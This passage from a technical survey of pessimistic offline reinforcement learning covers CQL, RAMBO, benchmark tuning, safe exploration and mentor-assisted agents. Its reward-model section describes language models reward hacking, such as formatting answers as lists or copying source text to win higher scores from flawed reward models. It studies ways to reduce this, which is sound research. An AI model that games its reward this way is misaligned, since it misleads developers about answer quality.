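where T is the number of steps before the best policy first crosses the border. If it crosses after 500 steps, the second term is only 1.3, but after 50 steps it is 121. The first term shows how little error the guarantee can tolerate. If ε is above about 0.005, the bound exceeds 200, the largest regret possible.

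According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), MOReL's detector flags a state-action pair as unknown when the ensemble's predictions differ by more than a threshold. If the networks agree on a wrong prediction, the detector therefore treats the pair as known. The detector also has no category between known and unknown. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, whereas MOReL's rule ends the episode at the first such step.

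*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this construction. It stops simulated runs in unreliable regions, which is equivalent to planning with a HALT state whose reward is zero. A reward of zero deters an agent only if it could expect a positive return by continuing. In a task where every step gives a negative reward, the agent would do better by entering the HALT state than by continuing.

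### Pushing down the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), as in ordinary Q-learning, without modeling the world. Each estimate depends on the estimated value of the next action, and the policy may pick a next action that the data don't contain. If the network overestimates that action's value, the error spreads back to every state that leads to the action, and no new data arrive to correct it.

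Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

λ · [ln Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ · (prediction error)²

The sum runs over all actions, and its logarithm is close to the highest Q. Training therefore lowers the Q of whichever action currently has the highest Q and raises the Q of the actions in the data. If the action with the highest Q is also the usual one in the data, the two effects roughly cancel.

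The effect is easiest to see for a single decision and a fixed policy π, with π's average Q in place of the logarithm. The training then settles on

Q(a) = r̂(a) − λ · [π(a)/μ(a) − 1]

where μ(a) is the action's share of the data. Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, π chooses them equally often, and λ = 0.1. CQL then raises A's estimate by 0.04 and lowers B's by 0.4, so π's estimated value falls by 0.18. In general it falls by λ times

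Σ π(a) · [π(a)/μ(a) − 1]

which is the chi-squared divergence between the policy and the data. It is zero if the two match and positive otherwise. CQL can thus overestimate single actions while underestimating the policy as a whole. For the full algorithm, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove that the policy's estimated value is a lower bound if λ is large enough and the policy changes slowly during training.

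CQL's plausible set is only implicit. Apart from a constant, the same penalty arises if an adversary can lower each action's reward by any amount g(a) but is itself penalized by Σ μ(a) · g(a)²/(4λ). The adversary is penalized least for lowering the rewards of rarely recorded actions, so the agent in effect guards against theories in which those actions yield less reward than they seem to.

The approximation fails because μ is a share rather than a count, so ten records and ten million records with the same proportions produce the same penalty unless the designer lowers λ as data accumulate. Buckman and colleagues' proximal agents had the same weakness. The pull toward the data is also harmful when the data are bad. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots and found that CQL's score fell as the share of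 random data rose.

### Training the model against the agent

*RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) comes closest to the maximin formula. Its plausible set contains every model whose squared total variation distance from the best-fitting model, averaged over the data, is below a limit. Outside the data, the models may differ freely. Unlike in a rectangular set, the limit applies to the model as a whole, so an adversary that changes the model more in one region of the data can change it less in others.

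A network can't search this set exactly, so RAMBO trains two opponents in turn:

1. The world-model first learns to fit the data in the ordinary way.
2. The agent practices in short simulated runs that begin from recorded states, and improves its policy.
3. The world-model then changes so as to reduce τ · V(π, T) − average ln T(s′, r | s, a), where T is the model and τ is a small weight.
4. The second and third steps repeat.

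The first part of the loss makes the model pessimistic by making simulated outcomes more likely when they are worse than the agent expected and less likely when they are better. The second part trains the model to keep predicting the recorded transitions. Since the second part applies only to the data, the first part mostly determines the model's predictions elsewhere. Cohen has proposed training an agent inside an adversary's world-model as a safety measure.

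The game may not find the worst theory. Finding it can be intractable when a set links different states, and training in small steps can stop at a theory that is bad but not the worst. Rigter and colleagues also fix τ instead of enforcing the limit on the model's error, so the exact set the agent has faced is unknown. For each dataset, they used either τ = 0.0003 or no adversary, whichever worked better, and they simulated only two or five steps at a time.

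### Benchmark scores depend heavily on tuning

Most tests of these methods use D4RL, a collection of datasets that includes recordings of three simulated robots running, hopping or walking. Each robot has data from a random policy, a half-trained policy, the training process itself, and a mixture that includes an expert. A score of 0 matches the performance of a random policy, and 100 matches that of an expert.

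In 2020, MOPO averaged 36.7 on twelve of these datasets, while the same algorithm without a penalty averaged 23.5. The penalty raised the score on eleven of them but cut it from 56.0 to 23.7 on the twelfth. An agent trained with the penalty could still outperform the behavior in its data. When Yu and colleagues gave a simulated cheetah data from running but rewarded it for jumping, MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best episode in the data and 2,971 without the penalty.

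CQL did about as well as earlier methods on data from a single policy, but much better on mixtures. On one mixture of random and expert data, it scored 92.5, while the best rival scored 53.0. With 1% of the usual data for the Atari game Q\*bert, it scored about 14,000, while its rivals scored less than 400. With 10% of the data, though, rivals beat it on two of five games.

RAMBO's tests give the clearest measure of what an adversary adds. Rigter and colleagues report an average score of 68.9 over the twelve robot datasets with adversarial training and 57.9 without it. All the methods with learned world-models did badly on six mazes where a four-legged robot must find a goal. MOPO and MOReL scored zero on every maze, and RAMBO averaged 11, compared with 51 for CQL. One proposed explanation is that agents trained in learned models are too aggressive and run into walls.

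Newer methods have passed all four. The comparison in Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, puts VIPO, a 2025 method that penalizes inconsistent value estimates, at the top with an average of 83.6. But the older methods' scores are also quite different from one comparison to the next:

| Method | Average in Rigter and colleagues (2022) | Average in Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) |
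|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 34.5 | 70.3 |
| CQL | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| RAMBO | 68.9 | 68.9 |

MOPO's average score doubled on the same twelve datasets, probably because of better implementation and tuning. That gain is larger than the difference between RAMBO's scores with and without its adversary, so small differences in such tables are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Researchers also usually tune a method by trying several settings in the true environment and reporting the best, which offline learning is supposed to rule out. When Rigter and colleagues chose RAMBO's settings from the data alone, its average fell from 68.9 to 65.5, a fairly modest loss. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes making this use of the environment explicit by giving every method the same number of real test episodes for tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons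 from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) studies the problem on a much larger scale, with 114 datasets, and measures how settings, tuning budgets and random seeds change scores and rankings.

### Averaging over theories and adapting

Some researchers reject the premise that an agent trained on fixed data should be pessimistic, because once deployed the agent can observe what happens and change course. Suppose it will act 100 times. A familiar action always earns 0.5, and a new one earns either 0 every time or 1 every time. An agent that never tries the new action earns 50 in total, while one that tries it once and then picks the better action earns either 49.5 or 100.

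A maximin agent does not try the new action, even with a perfect memory, because trying it lowers the agent's worst case by 0.5. An agent that averages over theories tries the action if it gives the better theory a probability above about 1%. The second kind of planning is called Bayes-adaptive because the agent maximizes its average over the posterior while accounting for what it will learn.

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, built an adaptive agent from an ensemble of value estimates. After each step, the agent gives more weight to the estimates that best match what just happened, and its policy chooses an action based on the state and the current weights. In one test, the agent had to recognize a picture to know which of four doors was unlocked. A policy without memory that misread the picture kept trying the same locked door,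 while the adaptive agent moved on to another and often succeeded even when only one member of the ensemble had read the picture correctly.

The gains elsewhere were smaller. After training on 200 mazes, the adaptive agent solved 31% of new ones, and a conservative agent solved 23%. With 1,000 training mazes, they solved 79% and 75%, a gap no larger than the variation between runs. The adaptive agent gained only slightly on the D4RL robot tasks. Ghosh and colleagues think this is because the data there rarely leave several clearly different strategies to choose between. These tests don't separate the effect of averaging from the effect of memory, since the conservative agents had no memory. On D4RL, the adaptive agent also used value estimates from a pessimistic method.

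Ni, Derman and colleagues tested the idea without lowering the reward when models disagree. Their agent, NEUBAY, has a memory and trains in an ensemble of 100 world models. Each simulated run uses one model from start to finish, so the agent can learn how that model behaves during the run. A run stops when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.

NEUBAY needed long simulated runs. After H simulated steps, the agent has to rely on its own estimate of the remaining value, and overestimates there do the most harm. That estimate is weighted by γᴴ, which for γ = 0.99 is 95% after five steps and 5% after 300. When the experimenters shortened the runs by lowering the limit on disagreement, NEUBAY's average on the twelve robot datasets fell from 80.1 to as low as 22.5. The number of models also mattered, with averages of 71.6 for 20 models and 65.9 for five.

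NEUBAY's 80.1 is close to VIPO's 83.6. It did worse on the other benchmarks, with 64.7 against 73.3 for the best rival on NeoRL, a set of narrower robot data, and 28.8 against 64.9 for the best world-model method on the mazes. Adding a penalty for disagreement, with weight λ, gave these averages:

| Benchmark | λ = 0 | λ = 0.04 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
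| NeoRL robots (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The table makes penalties look somewhat worse than they are, because the experimenters had tuned NEUBAY's other settings without one. It also averages over large differences between datasets. On one hopping dataset, a well-chosen penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY generally did best with poor or moderately varied data and worst with narrow data of medium quality, where it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets. Its designers suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

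This evidence shows that an agent can do without penalties in simulated tasks where a mistake loses some reward and the next attempt starts afresh. The argument for adapting is stronger still if training continues after deployment. Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that if a conservative policy gives an action almost no probability, that action is hard to recover later, even if it is good. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents HiP3, a method that trains a range of policies from pessimistic to optimistic and chooses among them according to the state while the agent learns online. HiP3 still measures uncertainty as MOPO did, by the largest predicted standard deviation.

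### When the doubt is about the reward

A language model has no such trouble with dynamics, because each word it writes simply extends the text. The uncertainty is about the reward. Developers commonly ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a reward model, another neural network, to score the preferred answer higher. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer y to y′ with probability

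1 / (1 + exp[r(y′) − r(y)])

where r is the reward. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. If it optimizes hard enough, it finds answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong, a problem known as overoptimization or reward hacking.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trains several reward models and rates each answer by either their lowest score or their average score minus λ times the variance. The invented example below shows when this works.

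| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Exploits an error in Model 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Exploits a shared liking for lists | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

If only the first two answers are available, the bad one scores higher under Model 1 and on average, but the good one has the higher minimum score. The pessimistic rule therefore selects the good answer and gains 0.5 in true reward. Once the third answer is available, the rule selects it and loses 0.3, because no model in the ensemble gives it a low score.

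Coste and colleagues measured the benefit by using a larger reward model in place of human judgment. In some tests, the language model wrote many answers and returned the one with the highest score. Pessimistic scoring nearly eliminated overoptimization in these tests and improved the final reward by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it without lowering the reward. These results held even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong.

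Taking the lowest score for each answer is more cautious than scoring the whole policy with the one reward model that rates it lowest. Suppose a policy answers two equally common questions, and one reward model scores the answers 1 and 0 while the other scores them 0 and 1. The policy averages 0.5 under either model, but the average of the lowest scores is 0. This is the same effect as the delivery robot's headwind in both directions, because the adversary can pick a different reward model for each question.

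Errors that the whole ensemble shares are a more serious problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data can score a newly trained policy very differently. Ensembles therefore helped, and helped more when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the final training differed. But some reward hacking remained. Language models learned to format helpful answers as lists and to copy more of the source text into summaries, and every reward model gave these outputs high scores. The reward models had all learned from the same comparisons, so none accounted for the possibility that lists merely accompany good answers.

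#### Guarantees for learning from preferences

Instead of sampling a few reward models, Zhu, Jiao and Jordan (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, calculate a whole region of them. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. The comparisons give a best estimate θ̂ of the weights and a confidence region around it. The pessimistic value of a policy is then

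θ̂ · [φ(π) − φ₀] − b · ‖φ(π) − φ₀‖

where φ(π) is the average of the features of its answers, φ₀ describes some reference answer, and b sets the size of the region. The norm is large in directions in which the compared answers hardly differed. A reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to every reward would not change a single preference.

By the same argument as for bandits, the regret is at most twice the penalty for the best policy, and b shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which a policy trained on the best-fitting reward keeps a fixed amount of regret however large n is, while the pessimistic policy's regret goes to zero as n grows.

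Real language models don't have a short list of known features. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, start from direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In DPO, the policy π itself implies a reward. Apart from a constant for each question, it is

λ · ln(π/π₀)

where π₀ is the original language model. Huang and colleagues change this to

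λ · [π/π₀ + ln(π/π₀)]

which adds a chi-squared penalty, the quantity that CQL also subtracts. The change takes one line of code but makes a great difference to rare answers. Suppose λ = 0.1 and an answer appears once in a million tries under π₀. With DPO, overrating it by 0.69 is enough to make it 1,000 times as common, relative to an answer whose frequency stays the same. With the added penalty, the same increase takes an error of about 101.

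Huang and colleagues prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, with regret that shrinks as 1/√n. Guarantees for DPO need much broader coverage. But the constant in the new bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards, so the bound is more useful for understanding which data matter than for estimating how many comparisons a developer needs.

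None of these guarantees would prevent the error about lists. Each assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. If people consistently choose lists over plain answers that are at least as good, further comparisons shrink the plausible set around the wrong reward, and the pessimistic agent becomes more confident in it.

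## How can an agent explore when every plausible model must be safe?

A purely pessimistic agent avoids actions it is unsure about, so it never learns which of them are safe. Optimism doesn't solve the problem if an accident is permanent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell (2025), in *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness*, reduce the dilemma to a "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Safe exploration therefore always depends on something the agent knows beforehand or can learn from someone else.

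### Where worst-case planning fits among safe methods

In their 2015 survey of safe reinforcement learning, García and Fernández classify methods by whether the designer changes the agent's objective or the way it explores.

| What changes | Category | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Worst case, inherent uncertainty | Judges a policy by its unluckiest outcome |
| Objective | Worst case, parameter uncertainty | Judges a policy by the worst plausible model |
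| Objective | Risk-sensitive | Weighs expected return against a measure of risk |
| Objective | Constrained | Maximizes return within limits on other quantities |
| Objective | Other | Uses measures from finance, such as value at risk |
| Exploration | External knowledge | Starts from prior knowledge, copies demonstrations or takes a teacher's advice |
| Exploration | Risk-directed | Uses a measure of risk when choosing what to try |

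Pessimism under model uncertainty belongs in the second row. It specifies how to value a policy but not how to collect data. Many safe exploration methods instead use the constrained criterion, which lets the agent be pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward.

The safety guarantee depends on what the constraint limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven types of constraint. The most popular limits the expected total cost of a run. If a crash has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, the agent may crash in one run out of ten. Stricter types require every step to be safe. The survey lists 17 works in which an agent learns by acting under the most popular type, and only one guarantees safety during training. Seven of the eight works that apply a fixed limit to every step provide this guarantee.

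### Growing a safe set from its edge

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, one of the simplest methods of the strict kind. The agent repeatedly chooses an option, such as a setting for a medical device, and observes a noisy reward. An option is safe if its expected reward is at least a threshold h, and the agent must never choose an unsafe one. The agent knows at least one safe option at the start, and it knows that the expected reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between options.

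SafeOpt models the reward with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every option, including untried ones. From these it calculates a lower bound, low(x), and an upper bound, high(x), on the reward of each option x. A new option x′ joins the certified safe set if some option x already in the set satisfies

low(x) − L · distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Suppose the options lie along a line that starts at 0, with h = 0 and L = 1. Measurements at 0 give a lower bound of 0.4 on the reward there. Since the reward can fall by at most 1 per unit of distance, every option up to 0.4 is safe. The agent then measures at 0.4, the edge of the safe set, where so far it knows only that the reward is at least 0. If the new lower bound there is 0.2, every option up to 0.6 is safe.

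If the true reward falls by 0.5 per unit and the measurement error is negligible, the lower bound at 0.6 is 0.1 and the set grows to 0.7, then 0.75. Each extension is half as long as the one before, and the edge approaches 0.8, where the reward reaches the threshold. If every lower bound stays 0.05 below the true reward, the edge never gets past 0.7.

SafeOpt chooses where to measure from two groups of certified options. The first contains options that might be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every certified option's lower bound. The second contains options that would enlarge the safe set if their reward equaled their upper bound, high(x). The agent picks the option with the widest gap between its bounds across both groups.

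The second group is necessary because rewards are often low at the edge of the safe set. In the example, the reward at 0.4 is only half that at the start, so an agent that seeks only high reward may never measure there. Sui and colleagues tested a simpler agent that always chose the certified option with the highest upper bound. On artificial problems, it sometimes got stuck because it didn't investigate low-reward options near the threshold.

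They proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never chooses an unsafe option and eventually finds one nearly as good as the best it could have certified. They also tested it on existing records of movie ratings and of injured rats' muscle responses to 126 configurations of electrodes on the spinal cord, so unsafe choices could do no harm. An optimistic algorithm without a safety limit soon chose options below the threshold, whereas SafeOpt did so very rarely.

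### What a barrier puts out of reach

Now suppose that the reward in the example is below 0 between 0.8 and 1.0, then rises steadily to 1.0 at option 3. Option 3 would be safe to choose at any time, but the agent can't find this out without taking a forbidden risk.

More data on the near side of the barrier don't help. Let z be the point where the reward first reaches 0. Since the reward changes by at most 1 per unit, the reward at any earlier point x is at most z − x, so measuring at x can certify options only as far as x + (z − x) = z. The best option the agent can certify is the one it started with, worth 0.4, so it gives up 0.6 on every choice.

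Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best reachable option instead of the best option overall. A second safe starting point beyond the barrier would let the agent explore that side too. If the options vary in more than one dimension, the agent may also find a way around it.

A smaller L makes the safe set grow faster but can certify unsafe options. With L = 0.4, the first measurement would certify everything up to 1.0, including the whole unsafe stretch. With L = 2, it would certify options only up to 0.2, so the agent would be safe but slow to explore. Choosing L is therefore part of defining the plausible set. The guarantee covers every theory in which the reward changes no faster than L, and no others.

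Later work has improved the reward agents earn while exploring. *Regret Bound for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gave the first bounds for this type of problem in which total regret grows more slowly than the number of choices made. Wachi and colleagues list two methods from 2023 that guarantee both near-optimal reward and safety during training when the safety limit changes from step to step, as a speed limit does along a road.

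### Being able to come back

SafeOpt can switch from any option to any other, but a robot has to travel and may enter a place that it cannot leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) adapts the method to this problem. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, is given where each action leads but not which states are safe. It enters a new state only if the lower bound on the state's safety meets the threshold and there are certified routes both to the state and back to the earlier safe set.

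In a simulation based on real terrain data from Mars, SafeMDP guided a rover through an area of 120 by 70 meters without knowing the heights in advance. Slopes steeper than 30 degrees could damage the rover, so the experimenters set the limit at 25 degrees to leave a margin. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that it could safely reach. A version that didn't check for a way back soon got stuck. A version that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of a crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A third version kept both checks but didn't try to enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements.

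The experiment used much narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. For a 5% chance of failure, the theorem's intervals after 100 measurements would extend more than 360 standard deviations in each direction, and an agent using them would hardly move. The experimenters used about 1.4 standard deviations, and a normally distributed quantity falls further than that below its mean about 8% of the time. They aimed for safety at each iteration instead of over the whole trip, and the margin of 5 degrees gave further protection. The rover's success is evidence that the method works in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee safety with intervals this narrow.

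#### When the way back is uncertain

In an earlier version of the Mars problem, the agent was also unsure where its actions would lead. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires that if someone recalls the agent at a random time, it can get home with at least a chosen probability. This probability accounts for both chance in the outcomes of its actions and uncertainty about which model is correct.

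An agent that plans its return using an average of the theories can badly overestimate its chance of getting back. Suppose it enters a room whose door always opens from the inside under one theory and never does under another, and each theory has a probability of 0.5. In the average model, each try has a 50% chance of opening the door, so the agent has a 99.9% chance of getting out within ten tries. In reality, it has a 50% chance of never getting out.

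Even if a way home exists under every model, the agent may not know which way to go. The exit might be on the left under one model and on the right under another, with a wrong turn being fatal. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works under enough of the models. Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so their algorithm uses a stricter condition that is easier to check. It plans with the average model but subtracts a penalty wherever the models disagree about an action's result.

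The experiment simulated a rover on a 2-by-1-kilometer area for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much the rover reduced the entropy of its map, a measure of its uncertainty about the terrain's heights.

| Required chance of getting back | Reduction in entropy |
|---|---|
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it quickly got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned its return with the average model did just as badly, even when the required chance of returning was 0.98. Caution about rival models therefore helped the rover learn more, and a moderate amount helped most on this map. When the required chance was 1, the rover could not explore, because its beliefs followed a normal distribution, which gives every height some probability. An agent that guards against every conceivable model has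 no safe first step, so any useful plausible set has to leave some models out.

The algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as home, so the safety level of 0.98 applies to each plan separately. Small risks can therefore add up over a long trip.

### Staying where the controller can recover

A drone or a walking robot can't simply retrace its steps, so it needs a controller that returns it to a stable state after a disturbance. A controller's region of attraction is the set of states from which it always succeeds, and engineers can identify such a region with a Lyapunov function. This function, v, is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, much like the energy of a swinging pendulum. If the controller lowers v at every step from every state where v is at most some constant c, except the goal, then a system that starts in this region never leaves it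 and eventually settles at the goal.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) applies this test while the agent is still learning how the system moves. It requires v to fall even under the least favorable plausible prediction. For example, let v(x) = x², and suppose that from x = 1 the agent expects to move to 0.8, give or take 0.1. At worst it reaches 0.9, where v has fallen from 1 to 0.81, so the state passes. From x = 2 it expects to reach 1.7, give or take 0.4. At worst it reaches 2.1, where v has risen from 4 to 4.41, so the state fails. If more data reduce the error to 0.2, the worst result is 1.9, where v has fallen to 3.61, and the state passes.

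The agent collects these data without leaving the region it has already certified. Among the state-action pairs whose plausible results all stay inside that region, it chooses the one with the most uncertain result. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions like SafeOpt's, an idealized version of this method eventually certifies about the largest region that the method can safely certify.

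In their test, an agent learned to balance a simulated pendulum, starting from a model that underestimated its mass and ignored friction. After 50 data points, the agent's certified region had grown, and the pendulum never fell. The experimenters again used narrower intervals than the theorem requires. The method also has to check every state on a grid. With 100 values per variable, a pendulum's two variables require 10,000 checks, but a drone with 12 variables would require 10²⁴.

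SafeMDP and this method both assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) extends this research to systems that move partly at random.

### Caution without a certificate

Designers can often let an agent make its mistakes in a simulator first. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) train an ensemble of models in many simulated worlds with different physics. The agent never learns which world it is in, so the ensemble's predictions reflect how much worlds can differ. When the agent enters a new world where accidents matter, it predicts many possible outcomes for each plan and scores the plan by the average of the worst half.

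Suppose a fast turn has four equally likely outcomes, worth 100, 90, 80 and −50, and a slow turn's outcomes are worth 50, 50, 40 and 40. The fast turn has the higher average, 55 compared with 45. But the agent compares the worst half of each turn's outcomes, which average 15 for the fast turn and 40 for the slow one, so it turns slowly. As it gathers data in the new world, its predictions become narrower, and it can drive faster if the bad outcome no longer seems likely. A second version of the method uses the ordinary average and subtracts λ times the predicted chance of a catastrophe.

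In the driving test, an agent trained with narrower cars had to drive a simulated car around a corner to a goal worth a bonus of 100. In another test, an agent trained only with poles between 0.4 and 0.8 units long had to balance a pole up to 2.5 units long. Zhang and colleagues report that their method earned higher rewards and had fewer catastrophic failures than rival methods in all four of their settings.

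Accidents can still happen, though, because the method protects the agent only if some of the ensemble's predictions include the danger. A new world may differ from the training worlds in ways that none of the predictions reflect.

### Doing no worse than the current policy

A hospital or company often has a policy that already works acceptably. Its managers may not know what absolute limit to set, but they know they don't want a new policy to be worse. This goal amounts to a constraint relative to a trusted baseline, and García and Fernández have no separate category for it.

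Conservative bandits, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2016, require the agent's total reward so far to always be at least a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned. Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 per round and the agent must keep at least 90% of that. After 90 rounds with the baseline, the agent has earned 45, which is 90% of what the baseline would earn in 100 rounds. It can therefore try a new arm ten times even if it earns nothing from those tries. This allows far more exploration than a limit on every step, but it makes sense only if later rewards can make up for earlier losses.

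#### Why the maximin policy can be worse

Planning for the worst case doesn't protect the baseline when an agent has a fixed record and can't experiment. In the three-theory example from the beginning, suppose the current policy is B, which is worth 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 under the three theories. The maximin policy is C, which is worth 0.5 under each. C has the higher worst case, but switching from B to C loses 0.3 if Theory 1 is true and 0.2 if Theory 2 is true, and those two theories have a combined probability of 80%.

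Designers can prevent such losses by accepting a new policy only if its worst case is at least as good as the baseline's best case. This test rejects C, since 0.5 is less than 0.8, but it also rejects many real improvements. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) gives a two-step example. In the first step, the new policy certainly earns 1 more than the baseline. In the second, both take the same action, which yields 10 under one theory and −10 under the other.

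| Policy | First theory | Second theory |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | −10 |
| New policy | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The test compares the new policy's −9 with the baseline's 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better under both theories. Even the baseline fails the test when compared with itself. The test wrongly evaluates the two policies under different theories, when only one can be true.

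Petrik and colleagues compare both policies within the same theory instead:

max over π of min over ν in M of [V(π, ν) − V(π_B, ν)]

where π_B is the baseline. The baseline always scores 0, so the best score can't be negative. If the true theory is in M, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline. In their example, the new policy scores 1 and the agent adopts it. In the three-theory example, A scores −0.5 and C scores −0.3, so the agent keeps B.

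Unlike in ordinary worst-case planning, randomizing can help here even if the plausible set is (s, a)-rectangular. In another of their examples, one change improves on the baseline by 1 under the first theory and by 0 under the second, and another change does the reverse. Neither change alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an average improvement of 0.5 under either theory.

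However, the calculation is NP-hard, even with a rectangular set. The adversary has to find a model that is both bad for the new policy and good for the baseline, so it can no longer solve the problem state by state with the robust Bellman equation. The problem becomes easy if the agent knows exactly what happens when it follows the baseline, because the baseline's value is then the same under every model and the task reduces to ordinary worst-case planning.

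Petrik and colleagues' practical method assumes this. The assumption is reasonable when the baseline produced plenty of data, but the guarantee no longer strictly holds if the baseline rarely took some of its actions. In a simulation of customers using a website, the method improved on the baseline even with little data, while trusting the nominal model could produce a much worse policy. The method also did best in most cases in a simulation of trading energy with a battery, although those results average only five runs.

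#### Falling back one action at a time

Baseline bootstrapping, which Laroche and colleagues introduced in 2019, copies the baseline policy where data are scarce instead of searching for the worst plausible model. The designer sets a minimum number of records. In any state where an action has fewer records than this, the agent takes that action with the same probability as the baseline does. It can optimize how it chooses among the other actions.

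Suppose that in some state the baseline takes A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, and that the data contain hundreds of tries of A and C but only three of B. The new policy keeps B at 10% and gives the remaining 90% to whichever of A and C has the higher estimated value. This prevents the agent from changing how often it takes B on the basis of three tries, but it also means the agent won't exploit B if it is excellent or avoid it if it is terrible.

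This is gentler than a penalty, which could lead the agent to drop B altogether. But it depends heavily on the baseline, so if the baseline's rare actions are dangerous, the new policy is likely to repeat them.

### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

In the Heaven or Hell problem, a person who knows the right choice could tell the agent in a single reply. Cohen and Hutter give their pessimistic agent a mentor for this reason, and other researchers have studied how much help agents need in general. The hard part is letting the agent become independent without leaving it to make a potentially fatal choice on its own.

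Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning (2019) lets an agent delegate individual decisions to an advisor. The agent keeps a Bayesian posterior over a finite list of theories, and its regret is bounded even though the environment may contain traps. Plaut and colleagues point out that this bound describes how regret depends on the discount factor and does not imply that the agent's average loss per step shrinks over time. The method also requires finitely many states and actions.

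Plaut and colleagues prove such a result for worlds that may have infinitely many states. Their agent acts for T steps and can ask the mentor at any of them what to do in the current state. They measure regret against the mentor:

regret = mentor's expected total reward − agent's expected total reward

where both begin in the same state and then act separately. They show that, under certain assumptions, both this regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than T. If the number of questions grew with the square root of T, for example, an agent would ask about 100 questions in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million. The share of steps with a question would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The actual rates depend on the problem.

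#### How safety leads to reward

The proof builds on an earlier algorithm by Plaut and others that was designed only to avoid catastrophes. That algorithm's total expected loss in safety, compared with the mentor's choices, shrinks toward zero as T grows. The algorithm learns only from the mentor's answers and never observes how safe its actions were, so the guarantee has to hold for every measure of safety that satisfies a smoothness condition.

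One such measure is the chance that the next state lies in a chosen set. The agent must therefore land in any such set nearly as often as it would by following the mentor, which keeps it from drifting into worse states than the mentor would visit. Since it also chooses nearly equivalent actions in those states, it earns nearly the same reward as the mentor, without needing to see its rewards. Plaut and colleagues describe the result as the first guarantee of this kind for general MDPs, including those with irreversible mistakes.

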